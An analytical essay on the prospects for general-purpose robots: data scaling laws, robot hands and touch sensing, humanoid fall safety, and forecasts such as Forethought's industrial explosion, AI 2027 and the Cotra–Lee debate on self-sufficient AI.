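The last row matches Goldberg's number by coincidence, and it is not a forecast, because Xiaomi tested only four tasks, all in the training data, and the result is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.3, reaching 99% would take about 7,000 years of recording, and with 0.25 it would take nearly 900,000. The 90% row varies less, from 200,000 to 800,000 hours, which companies can already collect. So a shortage of data is a much weaker argument against the household milestone, with its 80% success rate, than against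 the reliability that most manual jobs require.

The American company Generalist AI has the largest dataset with a published scaling law. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of manipulation data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. For these larger models, the company fitted the law L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error in predicting the next movements, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants. The company says that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its next model, GEN-1, had half a million hours of data, or 57 years, but the company acknowledges that the model "does not solve all tasks".

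A scaling law for prediction error doesn't necessarily apply to success, because a robot can predict nearly every movement correctly and still drop a cup after one small mistake. The Tsinghua group found that prediction error often failed to track real performance, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it did so closely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robots' performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing power, but concludes that researchers have not yet established universal exponents or a dependable link between prediction error and success.

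Most of the evidence suggests that variety in training data matters more than volume. Generalist AI reports that quality and diversity matter more than the number of hours. Physical Intelligence found in 2025 that a model trained on data from about 100 homes did roughly as well in a new home as one trained on data from that home. The test of π0.7 without its most varied data also supports this. Xiaomi's experiment can't separate the effects of variety and volume, because a random eighth of a dataset has fewer hours and probably fewer kinds of places and objects.

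Variety helps less with precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole and varied the clearance P. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m and n are constants and c is the finest clearance the system can achieve. Their fitted values imply that 70% success takes about 700 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 mm, 9,300 at 5 mm and 100,000 at 4 mm. The larger numbers are extrapolations, but they rise so steeply that buying more data soon becomes pointless. Adding a camera on the wrist or using a better expert for the demonstrations lowered c, which no amount of extra data from the old setup would have done.

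A bigger model can also partly replace robot data. In one simulated test, *ScaleVLA* (2026) gave robot models only five demonstrations of each task. The success rate rose from 39.4% to 77.4% when the underlying vision-language model grew from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. This favours companies that already own very large models, though such models are hard to run quickly on a robot.

### Where the data could come from

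Teleoperation produces the most directly useful recordings, because they come from the same kind of body that will do the job. But it is slow, yielding at most eight hours of data from eight hours of work, and each operator needs a robot. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot. The paper reports that success kept improving up to that amount of data, but the model completed only about 17% of attempts across 100 real tasks, even after a further 130 demonstrations of each task on each type of robot. Xiaomi's model reached 75% with a similar number of hours of data from grippers, plus robot data, but on four tasks that Xiaomi had chosen. The number of training hours is therefore a poor guide to performance unless the test tasks are also known.

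Wearable and hand-held devices let people collect training data without a robot. Generalist AI's workers wear pincers that the company calls "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Xiaomi has collected more than 100,000 hours of data with its grippers, and a separate AI model labelled all of it in about two weeks. Goldberg's one-year figure was out of date within three months, when Generalist AI announced that it had collected the equivalent of 31 years of data with these devices. Some data from robots is still necessary, and Xiaomi added over 7,200 hours of it to adapt its model to real robots. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI would need almost 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total, or about eleven years if it doubled that rate every year.

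Video of people could be cheaper still. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he argues that software can't recover finger movements from it accurately enough. Zheng and colleagues' results count against part of this objection. They used software to estimate hand positions from head-mounted camera footage, and the estimates helped a lot despite being noisy. After training on a further 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from matching scenes, their robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Goldberg's objection may still hold for ordinary internet video, because most YouTube clips show hands far less clearly than first-person footage does.

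More video isn't always better. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared three ways of labelling the same footage. With labels for hand motion, a robot's success rate rose from 58% at 1,000 hours of video to 75% at 3,000, then fell to 55% at 5,000, no better than with no video. The other two methods used labels that a network had learned from changes between frames. Over the same range, the success rate rose from 62% to 75% to 77% with one network, and from 63% to 80% to 85% with the other. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, but the 30-point gap between the best and worst methods at 5,000 hours is too large to be mostly chance. In *UniWAM*, human video began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours, so researchers who test with less could wrongly conclude that video is useless.

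Robots can practise without limit in simulation, but this works far better for running than for handling objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Wu and colleagues' model completed 87% to 89% of its attempts on a simulated benchmark, but only 17% on real robots. The tasks were different, so the gap isn't entirely due to the simulator, but high scores in simulation don't guarantee real ability. The blog post's suggested ratio of 100 simulated demonstrations to each real one comes from a study of particular tasks, and the post's writer doubts that it would hold indefinitely.

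A learned world model is meant to avoid the simulator's errors by learning physics from recordings. The network predicts what will happen after a movement, so a robot can compare possible actions before it tries one. *SWAM* (2026) trained such models on up to about 90,000 hours of video. A robot without that training, but with the same later training, failed every attempt at every task. *Motus2* (2026) found that prediction error fell steadily as the training data grew from 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video from stereo cameras. A world model gets more use out of each recording, but it can't reliably predict how materials missing from its data will behave.

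Practice by working robots has the most potential as a training source, because the data comes from the same kind of body the model will control and includes the robot's own mistakes. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers from Physical Intelligence say they want robots good enough to deploy partly because the internet has no free supply of robot movement data. But the fleets are still small. The roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 would take 50 years to record Goldberg's total, and most of them repeat one or two tasks. Researchers also have no good law for predicting how fast such a fleet would improve. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computing during a single attempt, not a robot that keeps building on its own experience.

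The most plausible route combines these sources. A company can use cheap human recordings to teach the model general movement, a smaller amount of robot data to adapt it to a particular body, and practice on the job to make it reliable. Generalist AI reports success rates of up to 99% in some cases after adding more than 550 hours of data for the particular tasks. That is a tiny fraction of the data needed for 99% success in general, as extrapolated from Xiaomi's results, but the company has to pay to collect more for each new group of tasks.

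### Whether more data is the right remedy

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks robots are held back by the lack of an internal model of how the world behaves, which more demonstrations won't give them. He points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. Xiaomi's dataset is already six times as long as that child's waking life, yet the child is far better at handling unfamiliar objects. LeCun wants robots to learn to predict the important features of a scene, rather than every pixel, and then plan with those predictions.

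Some evidence supports LeCun's alternative. V-JEPA 2, a model he worked on at Meta, trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories new to it, though these are simple tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studied how models of this type improve with scale. Its best curves suggest that the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with their present data and training, so his approach may run short of data too.

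The best reply to LeCun is that language models need thousands of times more text than a child hears, yet they became very capable. An inefficient method can still work if developers can get enough data, and robot models have kept improving as their datasets have grown. The comparison with a child also leaves out that evolution gave the child a body and brain suited to handling things, and that the child has a sense of touch, which most of these datasets lack. But companies could collect text that already existed, while every hour of robot data costs money, so inefficiency is a bigger problem in robotics than it was in language.

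Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, also thinks more data of this kind is the wrong remedy. He comes from research on legged machines, where engineers made progress by studying the physics of walking and building springs into the legs. The peg experiments give his view some support, because a better camera lowered a limit that more demonstrations couldn't. But many developers now train robots to walk and run in simulation instead of deriving every movement from equations, so learning from large amounts of data did eventually work for legged robots, once the data came from practice rather than imitation.

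Roboticists remain divided. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them held a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually surpass conventional engineering, but he told UC Berkeley News, in an interview carried by The Robot Report, that he did not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years. His forecast depends heavily on how fast companies collect data, and the rate of collection has risen sharply since he made it. If LeCun is right, the timing depends instead on an invention, and scaling laws cannot predict when someone will make it.

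## The limits set by hands, touch, power and safety

If robots' bodies are the main obstacle, better data and learning methods will not be enough to bring human-level robots soon. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even with ideal software, today's robots could not do every human task, because their hands are too weak and feel too little. It cites a NASA hand that could carry 9 kg, a research model called the Shadow Dexterous Hand that could carry 4 kg, and hands with only 17 or 94 touch sensors. Newer hands are much better on most of these measures, but they still wear out quickly.

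### Human and robot hands compared

According to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025), the human hand has at least 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move, and about 24 if the palm's slight folding counts. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 robot hands, and most of the robot figures below are manufacturers' claims taken from it. The lower grip figure is for a research hand in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), and the receptor count is from Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*.

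| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 20 to 24 | 20 to 22 in leading models, 6 in common cheap ones |
| Grip force | Up to 662 newtons in strong young men | 25 newtons in one research hand, 70 in a leading commercial one |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | Up to about 1,500 sensing points on commercial hands |
| Lifetime | Decades, with self-repair | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps |

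Robot hands no longer differ much from human hands in their number of joints. Unitree sells a hand with 22 motorised degrees of freedom for about $6,500, while the Shadow hand costs over $100,000. Pei reports a Xiaomi study of 1,827 factory procedures, in which hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15% to 38% higher grasp success than simpler ones. The benefit diminished beyond 23 degrees of freedom. Xiaomi has an interest in this result because it is promoting its own hand with 21 degrees of freedom.

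Grip force is further behind. To hold an object of mass m between two surfaces by friction alone, each side must press with a force of at least

F = mg / (2μ)

where g is gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5, a force of 70 newtons holds about 7 kg. A hand can carry more if its fingers hook under a handle, which is probably how one commercial hand has a rated load of 30 kg. Muscle also has an advantage over small electric motors. Fabisch and colleagues put its power at about 500 watts per kilogram, against 100 for motors. Hydraulic drives reach 2,000 but are usually bulky or hard to maintain.

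The short life of robot hands is the most serious problem for paid work. Pei writes that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would reach its limit in one to two months. One hand rated for just over 300,000 costs about $16,000. If it wore out at 300,000, each grasp would cost about five cents and a day's work more than $400, without counting the rest of the robot. Pei cautions that nobody can calculate real replacement intervals from these ratings, because the loads and definitions of failure don't match. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object, so heavy objects may shorten a hand's life drastically.

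Most laboratory tests are too short to show whether robot hands would last in industrial use. *ORCA* (2025) describes a hand that gripped a soft toy 2,250 times without breaking, and *MIDAS Hand* (2026) describes one that completed 5,143 grasps in two hours. Both totals are lower than the number of grasps in a full day of warehouse work. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports around 200 hours of tests on one prototype but leaves a rigorous durability study for later. In September 2025, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factories still mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups.

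### Brooks's argument about touch

When Brooks published his essay, Tesla and Figure had both said they would train humanoids largely on video of people at work. He argues that this won't produce dexterity, because video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

Brooks points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but engineers already had good ways to capture those signals and prepare them for a computer. Speech software, for example, typically splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record a touch, store it and replay it to someone else. Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robot models map current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem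 to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could still see the matches and feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand.

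The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman did light the match without touch, even though she had learned to do it with touch and had little chance to relearn. Yet Brooks told a reader that robots trained this way would be unable to learn the tasks at all, and that he was not arguing about speed. His example of finding the right object by feel in a bag's pocket is more persuasive, because an ordinary camera can't see into the pocket. Language models are some evidence against him, since they became fluent without any direct experience of the things they describe. He concedes that this surprised him.

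Developers have also begun to collect the missing data. Pei describes a model trained on about 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 kinds of touch sensor. Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticised, says the fingertips of its newer robot can detect the weight of 3 grams, and it feeds those readings to the network that controls the hands. In one experiment, touch improved a robot's performance by 53% when it inserted pins with sub-millimetre precision. That result supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but his prediction is weaker if the large companies now record touch data.

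Robots may need far fewer sensors than people have. Researchers reduced the sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. One experimental fingertip has about 8.3 million sensing points, so sensor density is no longer the limit in the laboratory. Sharing touch data is harder, because sensors differ so much that a model trained with one may work poorly with another. Simulation of touch is also still poor. A robot hand that learned in simulation to grasp by touch alone succeeded only 27% of the time with 20 real objects.

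Some precise work doesn't require a humanlike hand. Pei reports that one robot model averaged a 96.3% success rate on eight real tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice. Almost all such results come from simple grippers. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simpler mechanisms were enough to move an object within the hand, but more complex hands did a wider range of tasks. A general-purpose robot may therefore need a more complex hand than a single-purpose machine does, or several tools that it can swap.

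### The teleoperation test

A skilled person steering a robot can help show whether its software or its body is holding it back. The total slowdown compared with a person working by hand is the product of two ratios:

t(robot alone) / t(by hand) = [t(robot alone) / t(steered)] × [t(steered) / t(by hand)]

Suppose a chore takes one minute by hand, five minutes when a person operates a robot remotely, and 20 minutes when the robot works alone. Software as good as the operator would cut the robot's time from 20 minutes to five. Most of the four extra minutes compared with doing the chore by hand would come from the robot's body or from the controls, which often give the operator no sense of touch.

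Results so far suggest that software limits robots more than hand hardware does in many tasks that need fingers. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing included a contest for robot hands, with tasks such as picking up beans with tweezers and weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram. Autonomous runs earned twice as many points as remotely controlled ones, but Pei notes that teams found it much harder to qualify with autonomous robots. Evidence from prosthetics also suggests that a human brain can do a great deal with a very simple hand. According to Fabisch and colleagues, the winner of an arm-prosthesis race at the Cybathlon, a contest for assistive devices, used a hook powered by the wearer's own body.

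A reader's comment under Inference Magazine's essay goes further, arguing that because people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, an AI system that was broadly better than people should do at least as well with existing robots. It might do better, because it could read the robot's force sensors directly and would avoid the delays of a remote connection. Teleoperation therefore shows the minimum that the hardware can do. Teleoperators' results also depend heavily on the controls. In one user study, operators collected 17 times as many successful demonstrations with one system as with another.

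If existing robot bodies were good enough for most work, companies could already hire people in low-wage countries to operate them remotely. They rarely do, and a likely reason is that the robots are too slow. The household robot NEO's operator needed five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. If a person needs 15 seconds, the robot worked at 5% of human speed. At a rental cost of $3.12 an hour, matching one hour of human work would cost $62 even if the operator worked for free.

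Besides low speed, possible explanations include the privacy and liability problems raised by remote workers, the delays in long-distance connections, and the shortage, until recently, of suitable robots on sale. Software can catch up with operators on particular tasks, as π0.7 did at folding shirts. Further progress on those tasks then requires software that surpasses the operators, or a better body and sensors. For now, software seems to be the main limit on which chores a robot can do unaided, while hardware is a larger part of why it does them slowly.

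### Why a larger walking robot is more dangerous

Brooks also objects that humanoids are dangerous when they fall. People walk with springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors, which rapidly add energy when the robot starts to lose its balance. If the robot recovers, its legs absorb this energy by pushing against the ground, but if it falls, a metal leg can swing freely and hit someone hard.

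A robot's moving legs become dangerous faster than the robot gets taller. If every length increases by a factor of s, volume and therefore mass increase by a factor of s³. A leg moving at the same speed then carries s³ times as much energy, which is 3.4 times as much for a robot 50% taller and eight times as much for one twice as tall. Brooks treats eight as a minimum because larger robots need proportionally thicker legs, since the strength of a bone or strut grows only with its cross-section, s², while the robot's weight grows with s³.

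For the fall itself, even eight is too low. The energy released is

E = mgh

where h is the distance that the centre of mass drops. Since h also grows with s, the energy grows as s⁴, and doubling the height multiplies it by 16. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 620 joules, while a half-size copy releases about 39. In January 2026, Brooks described the danger as growing with the cube of weight, but his own derivation supports the cube of height.

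He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making robots lighter, but a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person who leans on it.

### Batteries and safety standards

In the same January post, Brooks wrote that humanoids had battery lives of minutes rather than hours and couldn't recharge themselves. The second claim is too broad, because UBTECH's newest factory robot can swap its own battery. A robot that runs for 50 minutes is available 94% of the time if it can change batteries in three minutes, but only 45% if it has to charge for an hour. A bigger battery would extend each run, but its weight would make a fall more dangerous. A robot that works in one place can stay plugged in.

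Safety rules are a harder obstacle for walking robots. Industrial robots have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot may fall over if its motors lose power. Brooks's former company made robot arms whose motors acted as brakes when they lost power. He says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for a walking humanoid.

Existing standards for robots that work alongside people were written with robot arms in mind, and Pei reports that many of their limits on contact force are still preliminary. Force thresholds also depend on the shape of the contact. In one study, the threshold for an impact on the shoulder was about 272 newtons with a cylinder but 168 with a wedge, which is closer to the shape of a tool or fingertip. As of November 2026, Pei had found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of hands with several fingers.

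Companies can still use walking robots behind barriers. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, said that work to extend the standards to humanoids was under way. The commenter conservatively estimated that a robot would be able to leave its enclosure safely in an industrial setting within 24 months, or by late 2027. Brooks replied that he doubted it would happen that soon.

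### Which limits apply only to humanoids

Wheels would remove much of the danger from falls and make an emergency stop simpler. They would also let a robot carry a heavy battery close to the floor. Brooks expects companies to adopt wheels, often with two-fingered grippers, and to keep calling the machines humanoids. Such a robot could meet the household milestone in a home without stairs. It would still struggle with jobs that involve ladders, scaffolding or rough ground, so legs or some substitute matter more for the milestone of doing most manual jobs.

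Giving a robot wheels instead of legs doesn't solve the problems of hands. Any robot that does varied manual work needs durable fingers or tools, enough force for the job, and some way to feel what its cameras can't see. One that lifts or washes people also has to control how hard it presses. If wheeled machines overcome these problems first, forecasts about physical work could come true years before forecasts about walking humanoids.

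## Forecasts that rest on AI doing the robotics research

AI may help people solve the problems of data, hands and touch. Several of the forecasts with the earliest dates for capable robots assume that AI will first become very good at office work and science, and will then do much of the robotics research or supply the missing software. In that case, robotics could advance far faster than its history suggests. How much faster depends largely on how much of the research can happen inside a computer.

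### Forethought's three stages

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that an industrial explosion would follow, in which robots build more and better robots and factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later because physical tasks are more varied than the tasks in AI research, and data about them costs more to collect. They also expect it to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do so. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of humanoids, even with a perfect design.

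In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI tells each of them how to do the job better while it reorganises whole factories. This requires no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output as follows:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The factor of three comes from comparing the top firms with the average. The final factor assumes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up manual work. Both factors look generous. Top firms often owe part of their productivity to better machines and richer markets, which advice can't supply, and doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output without more equipment and materials. Using factors of 1.5 for better-run firms and 1.3 for extra workers would make the total gain about fourfold.

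In the second stage, robots replace people task by task until a network of factories can make every part of its own machines. No single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the robot population would take about a year to double the first time, and they expect later doublings to be faster.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things and double in number within days or weeks. The main evidence is that small organisms reproduce quickly. Even fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number in days. But flies only produce more flies, so they don't show that engineers could design a machine that reproduces as fast and also builds power stations. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and this stage is its most speculative part.

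### Android Dreams, a scenario with dates

*Android Dreams*, an essay published on 13 November 2025, gives dates for a similar scenario. Its author had worked on Tesla's Optimus robot and at the start-up Dyna Robotics. The post that launched the essay, reproduced in *Research Notes*, predicts "EGI by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045", where EGI means embodied general intelligence. The essay uses invented companies to represent types of real ones.

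| Period | What happens in the scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | Waytek automates parcel sorting, towel folding and other narrow jobs one at a time, and has over 100,000 robots by 2030 | Data from teleoperation and exoskeletons is enough for simple jobs, and employers accept robots that start at 80% of human performance |
| 2027 to 2032 | Noumena trains humanoids on video of people at work and moves into factories, farms and construction | A few $75 cameras capture enough, and practice in learned world models takes robots past human speed |
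| 2029 | OpenBrain, a language-model company, solves long-term memory for software agents | The same method works for robots |
| About 2031 | OpenBrain's robot model does most tasks at an average human level in unfamiliar places | Video-generating models already contain knowledge of movement, and researchers can extract it |
| 2031 to 2045 | Humanoids spread to nearly all physical work, reaching homes last | Robots make robots, and factories can turn out billions |

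The 2031 milestone is nearly equivalent to robots doing most manual jobs at human speed and reliability, though "average human performance" does not specify how rare serious errors must be. In the story, robots surpass humans at most tasks some years later.

In this forecast, the robots depend on other AI, but not on AI doing the robotics research. A language-model company solves the last two problems using work it did for software agents and video, and superintelligence arrives only after 2045.

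Some of the early steps fit the evidence from 2026. Companies have already moved from teleoperation to cheaper wearable and hand-held devices, and Zheng and colleagues' results with human video came a year before the scenario's date for that method. The author expects that until about 2031, a humanoid will need data from a specific job before it can start that job. That already looks too pessimistic, because Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has done some short, unfamiliar tasks from a plain request.

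In the scenario, OpenBrain buys a humanoid maker that manufactures in China because it has no other chance of competing at scale. That step has become harder, because the US ban on future imports of foreign-made humanoids would keep new robots made there out of OpenBrain's home market.

The 2031 step is the weakest. It depends on discovering how to recover precise movements from ordinary video. The author cites evidence that training on video helps robots at small scale, but describes the discovery only by saying "After some time, OpenBrain researchers crack this puzzle." The mixed results of *LAPT-Scale* and Brooks's argument about touch are reasons to doubt that footage alone will be enough.

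For the 2045 prediction to hold in a world of about 9 billion people, factories would have to build an average of 12 million robots a week for the fourteen years from 2031, not counting replacements. Chinese companies in the scenario make humanoids "by the millions per week", which is compatible with that average if simpler robots also count and output keeps climbing.

The author expects the self-reinforcing loop of robots making robots to begin ten to fifteen years after the essay's publication, or between 2035 and 2040, because raw materials, factory design and conventional machinery all limit growth. Actuators make up 30% to 50% of a robot's cost, and human labour accounts for about 60% of the work of making them. If labour also accounts for 60% of their cost, eliminating it would make a robot only 18% to 30% cheaper. The author expects each doubling of production to cut costs by 20%,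 so automating actuator factories would save about as much as one to two doublings.

In this scenario, no one wins the race outright, because China leads in robot production and the United States in robot intelligence. China starts the manufacturing loop first, and its output grows to orders of magnitude above America's. American companies still compete in high-quality robots, and the United States keeps its lead in software and computing. OpenBrain succeeds early with the robot model but doesn't control the market, because a Chinese laboratory also develops one and China builds most of the world's robots.

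### AI 2027 and its authors' later updates

Superintelligence comes before the robots in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. By mid-2028, an AI system far better than the best human experts in every field advises the US government and runs much of the economy. The United States and China, each fearing the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations.

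People build the first factories, with the AI instructing them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Forethought's first stage. They convert existing plants to make robots, as countries converted car plants to make aircraft in the Second World War, and the robots then help to build better factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by a contributor to the scenario, most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

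A million robots a month is about 22 times the rate at which factories installed conventional industrial robots in 2024, and about 270 times the rate of humanoid shipments that Counterpoint Research counted in early 2026. A wartime conversion of factories might achieve a 22-fold increase if the robots were simple. A 270-fold increase would require humanoid output to double roughly every four months from mid-2026 to the end of 2028. To reach a million a month, the superintelligence would have to design robots that are both better than today's and easier to build.

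Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their software forecasts in both directions. Their main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

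If the scenario's robot predictions slipped in the same proportion, production would reach a million robots a month between mid-2029 and the second half of 2030. But the group measured the pace by things such as coding speed and computing power, and nearly keeping to schedule in software is little evidence about factories that the scenario doesn't start until 2028. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down, which is a large assumption for factories because they need land, power and building permits.

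AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, partly separates robots from superintelligence. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario still do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Some of the rest may have no need to work, but the group evidently thinks that AI well short of superintelligence could automate most manual jobs.

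Other scenario writers expect much less than an economy that doubles every year. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots only reach the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 cars, which served a few prepared cities, between 2028 and 2030.

### How much robotics research can run in software

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to better AI, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Robotics research faces both kinds. Inference Magazine argues that the speed of automated AI research won't carry over to robotics, because an AI researcher can test a better AI researcher entirely on a computer but has to test a better robot on real objects.

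The table divides the work roughly, drawing on that essay and on a 2025 paper about robot design.

| Research task | What AI could do in software | What still needs a physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | Write, train and compare them in simulation | Check that the robot handles real objects |
| Training data | Label recordings and build simulated rooms | Record contact with materials that simulators get wrong |
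| Body design | Adjust limb lengths, weight and gearing | Test cables, heat and wear |
| Touch sensors | Choose their spacing and wiring | See whether they survive a month of hard use |
| Artificial muscles | Propose materials and predict their behaviour | Make samples and measure them |

The design paper is Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*. They propose that robots' bodies and control programs should improve together, and write the problem as

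maximise over ψ [ maximise over π J(π, ψ) ], with cost(ψ) ≤ ε

where ψ describes the body, π is the control program, J is the robot's performance and ε is the budget. An inner loop trains the best controller for a given body. An outer loop then changes the body and starts again, using records of earlier attempts to predict which changes will help. Near-term studies could do this in simulation for quantities such as limb dimensions.

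Liu and colleagues concede that standard simulators don't fully model manufacturing limits or electronics, and that physical tests are slow because one change affects many others. For example, longer thighs shift a humanoid's centre of mass, which changes how it must walk. The paper proposes research, so it doesn't show that the loop would speed anything up. Two of the four researchers work for the robotics company DexForce.

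The physical share of the work sets a ceiling on the gains. If AI makes a fraction p of a project s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If s is 100, the project goes about 3.3 times faster when p is 70% and about nine times faster when p is 90%. Nobody has measured p for robotics as a whole, and it probably varies widely between tasks such as training a controller and inventing an artificial muscle.

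AI could also shorten the physical part by running many trials at once, though this helps some trials more than others. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 picks takes about 30,000 picks without a failure. At one pick a minute, that would take one robot three weeks or a hundred robots five hours. Adding robots doesn't shorten a wear test in the same way, because a single hand has to make all the grasps. Testing a hand that has to last 5 million grasps, or a little under two years in a busy warehouse, would take 81 days at the rate of the MIDAS Hand's two-hour trial. Testing ten designs in succession would take more than two years, even if AI produced each one instantly. Testing many designs in parallel would reduce the number of rounds, and harsher tests could shorten each round, but engineers would have to check that the harsher tests predict ordinary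 wear.

An essay in Inference Magazine uses the projects of ARIA, a British research funding agency, as a guide to the inventions robots need. One team is making a skin from a material that conducts more electricity when pressed. Another is building muscles that squeeze droplets of liquid between electrodes, and a third wants to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets. AI could suggest designs for all of these, but somebody has to make samples to find out how they behave. The essay concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of test cycles but not eliminate them.

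The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the software side of robotics research. For example, agents wrote their own control programs for simulated chores, and a model labelled Xiaomi's recordings. These cases show AI taking over programming and data preparation, but not inventing a better robot hand or running the physical trials itself.

An AI that could control existing robots as well as a skilled teleoperator would get around some of this, because the robots could run some of the trials themselves. But the robots would be slow and break often, so people would probably do most of the laboratory work at first. That fits Forethought's sequence, in which AI directs people before it has enough robots.

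### When AI could keep going without people

The loop of robots making robots is complete only when it no longer needs people. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee debate when that will happen in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died.

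Self-sufficiency is a different test from doing all physical work more cheaply than people. Self-sufficient robots could be expensive and clumsy, and they would not need to do jobs such as cutting hair. But they would have to do every job in a very long supply chain, without people to do the last 1%.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

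Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra leans towards software, where automated research would help most. Lee stresses hands, energy use and repairs, and he expects the move from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. His example is Starship, which makes four-mile-an-hour delivery robots for pavements. Six years earlier, he thought these robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as he can tell, the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

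Lee also doubts that companies will bother to automate the last few percent of the work in most jobs. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of it, with a person to load or fix them. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually do these remaining tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

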